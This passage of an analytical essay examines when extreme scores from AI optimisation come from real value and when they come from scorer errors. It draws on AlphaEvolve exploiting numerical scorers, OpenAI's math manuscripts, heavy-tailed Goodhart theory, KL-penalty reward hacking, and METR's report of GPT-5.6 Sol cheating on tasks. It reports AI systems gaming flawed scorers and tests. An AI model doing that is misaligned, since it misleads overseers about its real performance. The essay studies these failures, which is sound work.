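The researchers also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the scorer. The first problem they tried was to find a function that maximizes a certain ratio of integrals. When they let AlphaEvolve propose any function, it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the scorer's numerical integration to get an impossibly high score. Numerical integration usually samples a curve at a limited number of points, so it can give a badly wrong result for a curve that varies wildly between them. Earlier work had proved that the ratio can't exceed 0.411, so any higher score had to be an error.

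On a similar problem, however, the best genuine solution was also highly irregular. It was a step function with 50,000 parts, and it raised a lower bound from 0.889 to 0.961. Another team had independently reached 0.902 in the meantime. A rule against irregular functions would have rejected this solution along with the false one. Unlike the false one, it could be scored accurately, because a step function is constant on each interval and can't change unexpectedly between sample points. Georgiev and colleagues say they would restrict the search to bounded step functions with fixed step sizes if they tried the first problem again.

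On other problems, they did tighten the checks:

- For a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, they compared a fast scorer that used rounded decimals, which they call "leaky", with a slower one that used exact fractions. A related bound on sphere packing required extended precision and exact fractions.
- For a problem about overlapping triangles, they calculated areas with geometry software and confirmed them by sampling points.
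- For a problem about polynomials, they sampled each candidate at relatively few points during the search, then rechecked the results at more points afterwards.

The researchers tested one family of three-dimensional constructions further. A second AI system derived a formula for the size of each construction, and the researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes for several prime numbers. In one case, a third system turned the argument into a formal proof that a computer could check. In four dimensions, the proofs were too hard for the third system and there was no exact formula to compare, so the researchers checked the proofs by hand.

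Later projects had similar problems. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), AlphaEvolve was supposed to rank geometric singularities by their features, but some early candidates used a running count that revealed how far the process had gone. The researchers also had to watch for perfect scores that came from weak tests or faults in the scoring. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) separates the search, which uses ordinary rounded arithmetic, from the final check. For the check, the researchers convert the solution to fractions and recompute everything exactly, rounding logarithms only in the direction that keeps the claimed bound valid.

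Investigating a surprising result can also expose an error in the researchers' expectations. Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which values made an inequality about polynomials true, and they asked AlphaEvolve for examples that would rule out all the others. It ruled out fewer than they expected. When they examined its best examples, they realised they had overlooked a consequence of one of the problem's conditions. They proposed two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

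### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results have proofs in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain issues.

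Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Reports differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. The 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the collection, but this isn't an error rate, since nobody could have read all of it in a day.

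Independent assessments are still incomplete. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

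OpenAI had formalised the proofs in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and had taken responsibility for their correctness. That release had only ten results, which are far easier to check than several hundred.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. These would help readers estimate the starting odds that an unchecked proof is correct, especially if OpenAI also disclosed how often the model produced a convincing proof that was wrong. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether an unchecked manuscript is more like the example with ten errors for each real find or a case where nine proofs in ten are sound.

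A Lean proof doesn't settle every question either. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined a proof OpenAI had announced in September about the equations of fluid flow. They found that the Lean code doesn't match the written proof. For one lemma, the written proof states a bound that requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five, so it is weaker. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

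They explain the difficulty with a simpler case. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof of this, which wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, even though the written argument was wrong.

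How much this matters depends on what the reader wants from the result. If the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, the Lean proof is very strong evidence that the theorem is true, but much weaker evidence that the accompanying paper explains why. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

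A chatbot's opinion is a much weaker check. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, about the release, and it called one high-profile result "a serious hallucination". The result may contain a real error, or the model might give the same answer about any claim to have solved a famous problem. We can't tell how much its answer should change our estimate of whether the result is correct without knowing how often it rejects correct proofs.

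### The limits of testing

Checks can take a lot of computing power even in mathematics. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025) reports that scoring candidates is usually the step that takes the most. The researchers had AlphaEvolve rewrite one of their checkers, which made it up to 10,000 times faster. The new checker could itself contain mistakes, so it makes sense to run the slow original on the final candidates.

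Expert time is harder to save. In First Proof, a challenge that tested AI systems on ten research-level problems, experts soon questioned several solutions that had first looked credible, and Scientific American expected proper vetting to take days. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In late October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. According to Hindustan Times, a committee of five physicists is holding it back until its members are convinced it is correct.

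A check can also become less informative with repeated use. If each attempt is independent and has the same odds, retrying until something passes doesn't change what a pass means, and in the invented example the chance of a real find after a pass is still 64%. But AlphaEvolve builds on candidates that scored well, so an error that passes is likely to produce more errors that pass, and the check can become another proxy score that the search exploits. If this raised the proportion of errors that pass from 5% to 50%, a pass would raise the chance of a real find from 9% to only 15%.

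The usual precaution is to keep a second check out of the search. If that check is independent and still passes only 5% of errors, it would raise the chance back to 76%. But it will lose value in the same way if the developer keeps revising candidates until they pass it. Lean is much harder to exploit because a false step won't compile, but Bastounis and colleagues warn that an AI system could easily change an argument's meaning during translation to get code that compiles.

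Sometimes the only real test of an output is to use it, and that can do harm. Suppose an AI system proposes an unusual way to treat a city's drinking water, and the chance that it is an improvement is one in eleven. An improvement would give the city 1 unit of value for each year of use, while a failed trial would do L units of harm. If the city would use the method for a hundred years, the trial is worthwhile on average when L is below 10, but for one year of use L must be below 0.1. If a failed trial could poison people, L might be many thousands, and no realistic period of use would be long enough to justify the trial.

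The city could first try the method in a laboratory or a simulation. But a simulation is also a scorer, and it may leave out the same chemical reaction the original missed. If no safe test can settle the question, the engineers will have to decide without further feedback, and they have good reason to lower the estimate to account for their uncertainty.

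## Whether extreme scores come from extreme errors or extreme value

Engineers who can't safely test an unusual output have to decide how far to discount its score. A score far above the usual range must come from an excellent output, a huge scoring error, or some of both, so the right discount depends on how common the two are. People who distrust such scores think huge errors are more common than excellent outputs, while people who would rather use or test the output think errors are less common, or at least not so common that the score is meaningless.

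Statisticians describe this by a distribution's *tail*, which is how quickly probabilities fall as values get more extreme. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In symbols, if P(x) is the chance of exceeding x, then e^(tx) × P(x) grows without limit for every positive t. The examples below use Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom (t₃). A standard normal variable exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ draws, and a t₃ variable about once in 940.

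### Which tail is heavier

*Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of work on what to believe when two sources of information disagree. Here the sources are the prior, which puts an output's true value near zero, and a score of 10. If value and error are both normal with a variance of 1, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.7, which is far from both the prior and the score. With heavy-tailed models, the estimate is usually closer to one source instead, and the other loses some or all of its influence as the conflict gets more extreme.

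Which source they reject depends on which tail is heavier. The table gives an output's expected true value when the normal variables have variance 1 and the heavy-tailed ones follow t₃.

| Score | Both normal | Normal value, heavy-tailed error | Heavy-tailed value, normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 4.17 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 | 9.59 |
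| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 | 19.80 |

With a heavy-tailed error, the expected value peaks at a score a little above 3 and then falls back towards the prior average of zero, so an output that scores 20 has a lower expected value than one that scores 2. If the value is heavy-tailed instead, the developer should discount a score of 2 by about 40% but a score of 20 by only 1%.

Cunningham (2026), in *Too Much Good News is Bad News*, explains the pattern with *Tweedie's formula*. Suppose a score is the sum of a normal part, with an average of zero and a variance of σ², and an independent part with any distribution. If f(x) is the density of scores at x, the expected size of the normal part is

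−σ² × (slope of log f at x)

Under a normal distribution, log f falls more and more steeply, so a higher score implies a larger normal part. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, log f eventually starts to flatten, and beyond that point a higher score implies a smaller normal part. The t₃ density falls roughly as 1/x⁴, so the slope of its logarithm is about −4/x. The formula then gives 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.2 at a score of 20, close to the figures in the table. If the tail were exactly exponential, the slope would be constant and the expected normal part would level off.

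The formula gives the size of the normal part, but the developer has to know whether that part is the value or the error. The scores in the last two columns of the table have exactly the same distribution, because each score is the sum of a normal variable and a t₃ variable. Two developers could therefore see identical histograms of scores and be right to draw opposite conclusions about an output that scores 20. However many scores they collect, they can't tell which part is the error without some information about the true values or the errors.

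### When both tails are heavy

If value and error both follow a t₃ distribution, an output that scores 10 has an expected value of 5, as it does when both are normal. But the true value is unlikely to be near 5, because the score probably comes mostly from value or mostly from error. There is about a 44% chance that the true value is below 3, a 44% chance that it is above 7, and only an 11% chance that it is in between.

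This makes a test much more valuable. Suppose the developer also has a familiar output that is certainly worth 6. Without a test they should take it, since the unusual output is worth 5 on average. Learning the unusual output's exact value first would raise their average result from 6 to about 7.6. In the normal case, where the value is almost certainly between 3 and 7, the same test would add only about 0.03.

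The odds depend on how large the errors are relative to the differences in value. If both follow t₃ distributions but the errors are typically twice as large, the odds that a very high score is a mistake are 8 to 1, because the probability in a t₃ tail grows with the cube of the scale. If rare outputs vary twice as much in value as common ones and the scorer's errors on them are also twice as large, both tails grow by a factor of 8 and the odds stay the same. Rarity is then no reason for extra suspicion, as with normal distributions.

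### Selection with independent errors

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, try to supply the exact conditions that *Goodhart's Curse* left open. They treat optimisation as keeping only outputs that score above a threshold, assume that the error is independent of the true value, and ask what happens as the threshold rises without limit.

If the error is heavy-tailed and the value's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average value of the selected outputs falls back to the average of all outputs as the score cutoff rises. Thomas and Kwa call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, although the result is only as bad as not selecting at all. With normal value and t₃ error, outputs that score above 10 are worth about 0.3 on average, and those above 100 about 0.03. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential, as with normal or bounded errors, the average value of the selected outputs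 grows without limit for any distribution of value that has a finite average and no upper limit.

With normal error, higher quality makes an output much more likely to pass the threshold. An output worth 0 needs an error above 5 to score above 5, while an output worth 1 needs an error above 4, which is about 110 times as likely. With t₃ error and a high threshold, quality makes almost no difference, as in the simulated industry where firms survived because of fat-tailed luck.

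Thomas and Kwa apply this to a plan for using AI to do alignment research, in which people generate many proposals and keep those that human raters score highly. They don't know whether the quality of such proposals is heavy-tailed, so they recommend making sure the raters' errors aren't heavy-tailed. They also doubt their assumption that these errors are independent of quality. More complicated plans probably vary more in value and are also harder to judge, though some very good outputs, such as formal proofs, might be easier to judge.

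A commenter on the post suggests averaging many independent evaluations, since averages tend towards a normal distribution, but this approximation is less accurate in the tail than near the middle. A single t₃ error exceeds 10 about once in 940 scores. The average of three exceeds 10 about once in 8,000, because one enormous error can pull up the average. The median of three exceeds 10 only about once in 300,000, because at least two scorers have to make an error that large on the same output. The median is therefore better for a developer who fears rare, enormous errors, but neither method helps much if the scorers share the same flaws.

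### Why a KL penalty can fail

*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that when scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average score by a very large amount while incurring only a very small KL penalty. It does this by making extreme scores much more likely than before, but still rare.

Suppose the base model's scores follow a t₃ distribution. Outputs that score above 1,000 then occur about once in 900 million draws. If training raises this to once in 1,000, the average score rises by about 1.5, and the KL divergence is only about 0.013. The model could get the same increase with a divergence of about 0.00003 by producing outputs that score above a million once in every million answers. If the scores were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, an increase of 1.5 would need a divergence of at least 0.375.

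Whether the extreme scores come from errors or from real value, nearly all of the model's answers are the same as before. If the scores are errors, the average score has risen a lot and the penalty is very small, but the average true value has hardly changed. The paper shows that when scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

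The chi-squared penalty would prevent this trick, since the chi-squared divergence is about 450 for the first change and about 450,000 for the second. The penalty would fail in the same way only if the tail were heavy enough to give the scores infinite variance, which for a t-distribution means two or fewer degrees of freedom.

These proofs show that bad solutions exist, but not that training will find them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* says the outcome depends on how training proceeds. It says the score and the divergence will more likely grow together under the usual penalty, which may leave room for real improvement. According to the paper, failure is more likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed level, because making a few exploits more extreme raises the average score more, for the same divergence, than improving ordinary answers does.

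Developers could avoid the problem by capping the scores. That is harmless if enormous scores are always mistakes, but less so if they sometimes reflect enormous value. The paper's example is a stock-trading system. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a system with capped rewards would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### When errors depend on value

Light-tailed errors are no guarantee of safety if the scorer makes larger errors on some outputs than on others. In a counterexample from *Catastrophic Goodhart*, true values follow a standard normal distribution. The scorer is perfect on outputs worth more than 1 or less than −1, but on those in between it makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. About one output in 800 scores above 6, and practically all of them come from the middle group. However high the threshold goes, the average true value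 of the selected outputs never exceeds 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because outputs near the top of the middle group need slightly smaller errors to pass.)

If the errors instead affected only outputs worth less than −1, almost every output scoring above a high threshold would be worth less than −1. Selecting for high scores would then do worse than drawing at random, even though the scorer is unbiased at every level of true value. This can't happen if the errors are independent of true value, though Thomas and Kwa leave the proof as an exercise.

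Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two kinds of dependence in general. In the first, value and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and a covariance of c. Among outputs with very high scores, expected value rises with the score at a rate of

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 2 and b = 1, the rate is 0.67 if value and error are independent. It falls to 0.63 when their covariance is 0.5, because good outputs also tend to be overrated, and rises to 0.75 when the covariance is −0.5. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case *benign*. The correlation between score and value among the selected outputs shrinks towards zero, but their average value keeps rising.

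Their result requires value to vary more than error. When it doesn't, the rate can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the rate is −0.25, so each extra point of score lowers the expected value by a quarter of a point. Such a scorer overrates bad outputs by so much that they score higher than good ones, even without a heavy tail.

In their other case, true value is always positive and averages 1, while the error is heavy-tailed and largest for the worst outputs. In one version, the chance of an error above 3 is about 0.03% for an output of average value and 92% for an output with a value of 0.01. As the threshold rises, the average value of the selected outputs falls towards zero, the lowest possible value. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this *strong* Goodhart, because strong selection here is much worse than no selection.

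They also report the surprising result that average value falls faster as the score threshold rises when the error's tail is lighter. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x², outputs that score above 100 are worth about one ten-thousandth on average. If the chance is 1/x³, they are worth about one millionth. But this comparison uses the same threshold for both tails, and a score above 100 is much rarer with the lighter one. If the developer instead keeps the top one in a million outputs, the average value is about one millionth in both cases. A lighter tail therefore doesn't reduce the average value under best-of-N, which selects by rank.

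The example is a single constructed case, and Majka and El-Mhamdi leave the problem of heavy-tailed value with dependent errors unsolved. Still, the example shows that a developer needs to know which outputs the large errors fall on, as well as how the tails of error and value compare.

### The evidence from Bing

Some of the best data on the tail of true value come from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Its engineers, like Meta's, test changes in online experiments called *A/B tests*. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) ask in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* whether most of the gains from such tests come from typical ideas or from a few rare, unpredictable successes.

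An early draft, *A/B Testing* (2018), used about 1,505 Bing experiments with an average of about 20 million users each. The best-fitting t-distribution for the ideas' true effects had between one and two degrees of freedom, which means its tails are heavy enough to make the variance infinite. A later guide by Azevedo, Deng and two of the same colleagues, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019), estimates 1.31 degrees of freedom and also cites evidence of heavy tails at Facebook and eBay. A typical idea changes Bing's main performance measure by a few thousandths of a percent, while the standard error of a typical test is about 0.022%. Most modest gains are therefore luck, but because the true effects have such heavy tails, most very large gains are real.

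The next table shows what this means for individual results. Its middle column uses a normal prior with roughly the same mean and variance as the Bing data. The figures follow from the guide's parameters and decision thresholds.

| Measured gain | Expected true gain, normal prior | Expected true gain, heavy-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.054% | 0.021% | 0.010% |
| 0.081% | 0.031% | 0.050% |
| 0.200% | 0.079% | 0.194% |

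With a normal prior, the company should discount every gain by about 60%, whereas with the heavy-tailed prior it should discount the smallest gain in the table by about 80% and the largest by 3%. The guide concludes that outliers "should not be shrunk very much". This result is the strongest evidence against automatically distrusting extreme scores, because it comes from real ideas at a large company.

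This conclusion, however, depends on the errors being normal. Azevedo and colleagues justify that assumption by the random assignment of users and the size of the tests, since an average over millions of independent users has a nearly normal error. Cunningham agrees that the sampling error is normal but adds that engineers sometimes set up a test incorrectly, and he thinks the resulting errors have an even heavier tail than the true effects. He finds a gain of 2% with a margin of 1% very persuasive, but he would attribute a gain of 50% with the same margin to a misconfigured test.

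The Bing estimates can give a rough idea of how large a gain must be before it is more likely to be a fault than a real effect. Extrapolating the fitted tail suggests that about one idea in 700 has a true effect above 0.2%, and about one in a million has one above 50%. Suppose that, at either threshold, a fault produces a false gain that large in one test in 10,000. A gain above 0.2% is then real about 93% of the time, while a gain above 50% is a fault about 99% of the time. So the company should heavily discount modest gains and distrust enormous ones, but believe the large gains in between.

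The fault rate of one in 10,000 is invented, and Cunningham gives no data on how common faults are. But the extrapolation would have to be wrong by a factor of a hundred to make a 50% gain as likely to be real as false. Experienced practitioners seem to share his view. In slides on experimentation at Microsoft, Dmitriev (2016) cites Twyman's law, that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. He also notes that over half of Bing's traffic comes from automated programs, which can badly distort results.

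The case for normal errors is much weaker for a reward model. Its score for an answer comes from one neural network, not an average over 20 million independent users, so there is no statistical reason to expect normal errors. The Bing result therefore doesn't justify trusting a reward model's outliers, even if the quality of language-model outputs is as heavy-tailed as the quality of Bing's ideas.

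### Measuring the tails of a real scorer

The most direct way to measure a scorer's errors is to compare its scores with a trusted check on the same outputs. If a developer checks 1,000 randomly chosen outputs and finds no huge errors, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 1 in 333, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a best-of-512 search would include at least one badly overrated output about 79% of the time. Scoring 100,000 outputs and checking only the top hundred is more efficient. This measures how good the extreme scorers are, which is what the developer wants to know, but it doesn't cover a search that goes deeper than one in a thousand.

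Companies that run online experiments can also measure error without knowing any true effects. In an *A/A test*, both groups see the same version, so any difference between them is error. Dmitriev recommends these tests for finding faults. *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (2019), a study of sales at eBay, simulated a thousand of them with two million users in each group. Large samples matter, since Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the test statistic was visibly not normal when they compared groups of 100 and 1,000 users on the number of videos each user had published.

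The equivalent of an A/A test for a reward model would be to score pairs of answers known to be equally good, such as the same solution in two layouts. An A/A test can't reveal every fault, though. If new code breaks click logging, an A/A test won't reveal it because the new code never runs. Similarly, pairs of ordinary answers can't reveal errors that occur only on unusual ones.

Splitting each experiment into two random halves and using one to predict the other separates sampling noise from whatever persists. Azevedo and colleagues credit this method to Coey and Cunningham. But a persistent fault affects both halves, so it looks just like a real effect. Repeating the whole experiment with a new implementation is a better test but requires a great many users. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner’s Curse* (2026) reports eight such replications with a median of 2.4 million users, and even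 these were too small to reliably measure changes in revenue per user or purchase rates.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* examined the scores of two open reward models without a trusted check. If the scores are light-tailed, the errors probably are too, because a heavy-tailed error would normally show up in the scores. The researchers used one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model. They compared the scores with a normal distribution and applied the *Hill estimator*, which averages the logarithms of how far the highest values exceed a cut-off and should settle on a steady figure if the tail follows a power law. The estimate didn't settle, and the scores looked roughly normal. The smaller reward model's scores for random strings of tokens also looked normal, but Starling's were ambiguous.

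They also ran an automated search for strings that Starling would score highly. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of about 13, which is far less gain per unit of divergence than in the heavy-tailed example.

This is some reassurance about one reward model, but it doesn't explain earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues. They found that true quality falls when training optimizes too hard for a reward model's score, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. The researchers think the errors probably depend on true value. They also allow that a better search might find heavy tails, or that the reward models in the earlier experiments might have had them.

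Neither sampling nor search can rule out a very rare fault. There are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences of the kind the researchers searched, so they could try only a tiny fraction. Suppose a scorer's errors are normally distributed except on one output in a million, which it overrates by 1,000 points. A sample of 30,000 outputs has only about a 3% chance of including such an output. Otherwise, the errors will look light-tailed in every plot and estimate. But a search through ten million outputs will almost certainly pick one of the exceptions.

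## Whether rare high scorers prove worse in practice

Samples of a scorer's errors can easily miss a rare fault. A more direct approach is to select high-scoring options and then check how good they are. Researchers have done this with chatbot answers, refugee placements, research ideas and proteins, but hardly any of their studies test the claim behind a rarity penalty.

The claim that rare high scorers prove worse means that, among outputs with the same score, the rare ones are worse than the common ones. It is easily confused with the weaker claim that top scorers in general are worse than their scores suggest. Suppose outputs that score 9 out of 10 are worth 6 on average, and a third of them are rare. If rare and common ones are both worth 6, they all fall short of their scores, but a developer gains nothing by finding out which are rare. If the rare ones are worth 4 and the common ones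 7, the developer should choose a common one. The average is 6 in both cases, so a study that reports only the average can't show which one holds.

### When more selection makes answers worse

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that quality, measured by a second reward model standing in for true value, rose and then fell as selection by a proxy reward model got stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* tries to work out mathematically when best-of-N produces this rise and fall.

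The paper ranks all the outputs a model could produce by proxy score and gives each one a percentile u between 0 and 1. If r(u) is the average true value of outputs at percentile u, the winner of N draws has an average true value of

∫₀¹ r(u) × N × u^(N−1) du

As N grows, the weight N × u^(N−1) shifts towards the top percentiles. In the paper's toy example, r(u) is proportional to u¹² × (1 − u), so true value peaks at about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the 100th. If the best possible output is worth 1, the average true value is 0.19 for a single draw, 0.68 for best-of-12, 0.32 for best-of-80 and 0.03 for best-of-1,000.

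The paper's main theorem states that, as the number of draws N grows, the average true value rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. The theorem's title refers to the "inevitability" of reward hacking, but the theorem allows for steady improvement. When N is already very large, more draws help if true value is still rising with the score at the very top of the ranking, and do harm if it is falling there.

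The theorem is stated for any bounded true value, which is too strong. Suppose outputs between the 90th and 99th percentiles of score are good and worth 1, those between the 99th and 99.99th are exploits worth 0, and those above the 99.99th are good again. Everything below the 90th percentile is worth 0. The average true value of the highest scorer is then 0.09 for a single draw, rises to 0.71 at 25 draws, falls to about 0.05 at 450, and climbs back to 0.63 at 10,000. It turns twice, which contradicts the theorem. The proof wrongly applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with N. The conclusion holds if r(u) turns at most once. A developer who tried up to 500 draws in this example would see what looks like ordinary reward hacking, with no sign that the very highest scorers were good.

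In one of their two experiments, the researchers reversed the ranking of the best summaries of a Reddit post, so they built in the decline they observed. The other, mentioned earlier, is more informative. A small language model wrote 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the "gold" scores. The researchers trained much smaller reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 preference labels from AlpacaRM, sometimes with 25% label noise, and used them to select answers.

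The results varied between runs, even within one experimental setup. In some runs the gold score rose and then fell as N grew, a pattern that was more pronounced with noisy labels. In others it fell from the start, so a developer would have done best to take one answer at random. In still others it fell or stayed flat at first and then rose at large N. The researchers call this "reward grokking" and don't explain it.

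These experiments test whether selecting for high scores leads to worse answers, not whether rare kinds of answer are the cause. An answer in the top 0.1% has a rare score by definition, but it may be a common kind of answer.

Something similar happens in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies models trained to satisfy rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. In one medical experiment, the score on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%. In a science experiment, the benchmark score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The paper reports the most damage in settings unlike the training data. This suggests a problem with unfamiliar questions, but it doesn't show that rare answers are worse, because a model can give a very common answer to an unfamiliar question.

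Exploits that inflate a score are also not necessarily rare. METR, a research organisation, estimates an AI system's *time horizon*, which is the length of task that the system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol if cheating counted as failure, and over 270 hours, more than twenty times as long, if it counted as success. These estimates don't show how unusual the cheating solutions were among the model's attempts. If the model cheated routinely on some tasks, a rarity penalty would have favoured the cheating.

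### Do reward models err more on unusual answers?

A few studies measure how unusual each answer is. *InfoRM* (2024) describes a reward model that compresses each answer into an internal summary meant to keep only the information relevant to human preferences. The researchers compared the summaries of answers from before and after reinforcement learning, and used GPT-4 to judge which of the later answers were over-optimised. Most of the answers judged over-optimised had summaries far from those of the earlier answers.

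*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures how unusual an answer is by its *Mahalanobis distance*, which is its distance from the average answer, adjusted for how much ordinary answers vary in each direction. If ordinary answers vary by 0.5 along one direction and by 4 along another, a shift of 2 counts as four units along the first and half a unit along the second. Answers that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking had consistently larger distances than other answers from the same trained model.

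This is the best evidence here that unusual answers are worse, but it doesn't compare answers with equal scores. Hacked answers may have had higher scores than the rest, in which case the developer might learn little from their distance beyond what the score already shows. The labels could also be biased, since GPT-4 may have been more likely to label an answer as hacked if it looked odd.

Even if most hacked answers are far from the average, most answers far from the average may be honest. Suppose 90% of hacked answers are far from the average, compared with 5% of honest ones. If 2% of all answers are hacked, only 27% of the far ones are. A developer who rejected every far answer would throw away almost three honest answers for each hacked one. The proportions could be very different among the highest scorers, so the comparison has to be made there.

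Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report the opposite pattern in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They trained three versions of a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with weak, medium and strong penalties for departing from the original model. They then trained each version further, using the average score of three reward models, and tracked its accuracy on school mathematics. On average, the version with the strongest penalty gave answers closest to the reward models' training data, yet the reward models disagreed most about its answers. It also had the worst score on the paper's measure of reward hacking, 145.8, compared with 43.0 and 31.1 for the other two.

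If this held up, it would be a problem for anyone who uses distance from the training data to estimate error. But the paper compares only three versions, and three values in random order would fall in the predicted order one time in six, so the ordering can't support the paper's claim of p < 0.05. The paper also contradicts itself about distance, because its diagram of the proposed mechanism describes the same answers as far from the reward models' training data. And the reward models were trained on general chat, so all the mathematics answers may have been unlike their training data.

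Sahoo and colleagues compare averages for whole models, so even a larger study of the same design couldn't show what happens to individual answers with equal scores. The caution study described earlier also reports only how often the selected answer was correct, not how rare and common answers with the same score compared.

### Accurate models that promise illusory gains

Outside language models, *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* shows how errors on rare options can mislead a decision even when a model is accurate on past data. In its first example, the true outcome of a treatment rises from 0 to 1 as the dose increases to 99% of the maximum, then drops back to zero at the maximum. If past doses were spread evenly, the best-fitting line through the origin has a slope of 0.995 and explains 96% of the variation in past outcomes. But the line is highest at the maximum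 dose, so a decision based on it would choose that dose, where it predicts an outcome of 0.995 and the actual outcome is zero.

Almost all the error falls in the last 1% of doses, which barely affects the average, but the recommended dose is also in that range. More data doesn't help because a straight line can't fit a curve, and a line fitted to separate data would make the same mistake.

A more flexible model can fail for a different reason. The paper's second example has two locations for refugees, A and B, and a personal trait x, such as work experience, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The outcome is 2x plus noise in both locations, so neither placement is better than the other. Nearly everyone in the past data went to B, so it is hard to tell from the data whether x helps everywhere or mainly in B.

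Many statistical methods handle such cases by keeping all their estimated effects small, a practice called *regularisation*. The method in this example splits the effect of 2 equally, attributing 1 to the trait in general and 1 to the trait in B. It still correctly predicts 2x for B, but it predicts x for A. For someone with x = −1, it predicts −2 in B and −1 in A, so it recommends A, with a predicted improvement of 1. The true outcome is −2 in both places. Averaged over everyone, the predicted improvement is about 0.4, but the true improvement is zero.

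This does match the claim about rarity. The model predicts an outcome of −1 both for a person with x = −0.5 in B and for a person with x = −1 in A. The actual outcome is −1 in B, the common placement, but −2 in A, the rare one. The model also underestimates outcomes in A for people with positive x, but none of them are placed there, so nobody benefits from those errors.

As with the straight line, evaluating the choice on separate data doesn't help, because a second model trained on data from different refugees would split the effect in the same way and show the same false gain. A developer with two reward models trained by the same method on similar data could have this problem even if the datasets don't overlap.

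Shrinkage can also mislead. In this example, it pulled the estimate for the rare placement towards the average, which made a bad placement look better than it was. A pessimistic rule would have been safer. Shrinkage is right on average only if its assumptions are roughly right, and in this example they aren't.

### Testing the gains on refugee data

The paper also simulates a full refugee-matching system, with 43 locations, 33,000 past placements and 1,000 new arrivals per run. In the simulation, a person's chance of finding work is half a personal effect and half a location effect. Sending someone to a better location therefore helps them exactly as much as it harms the person who loses the place, so when every location is full, no rearrangement can change the expected number of people in work. The models nevertheless predicted employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates of the gains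 from real refugee matching range from 22% to 75%.

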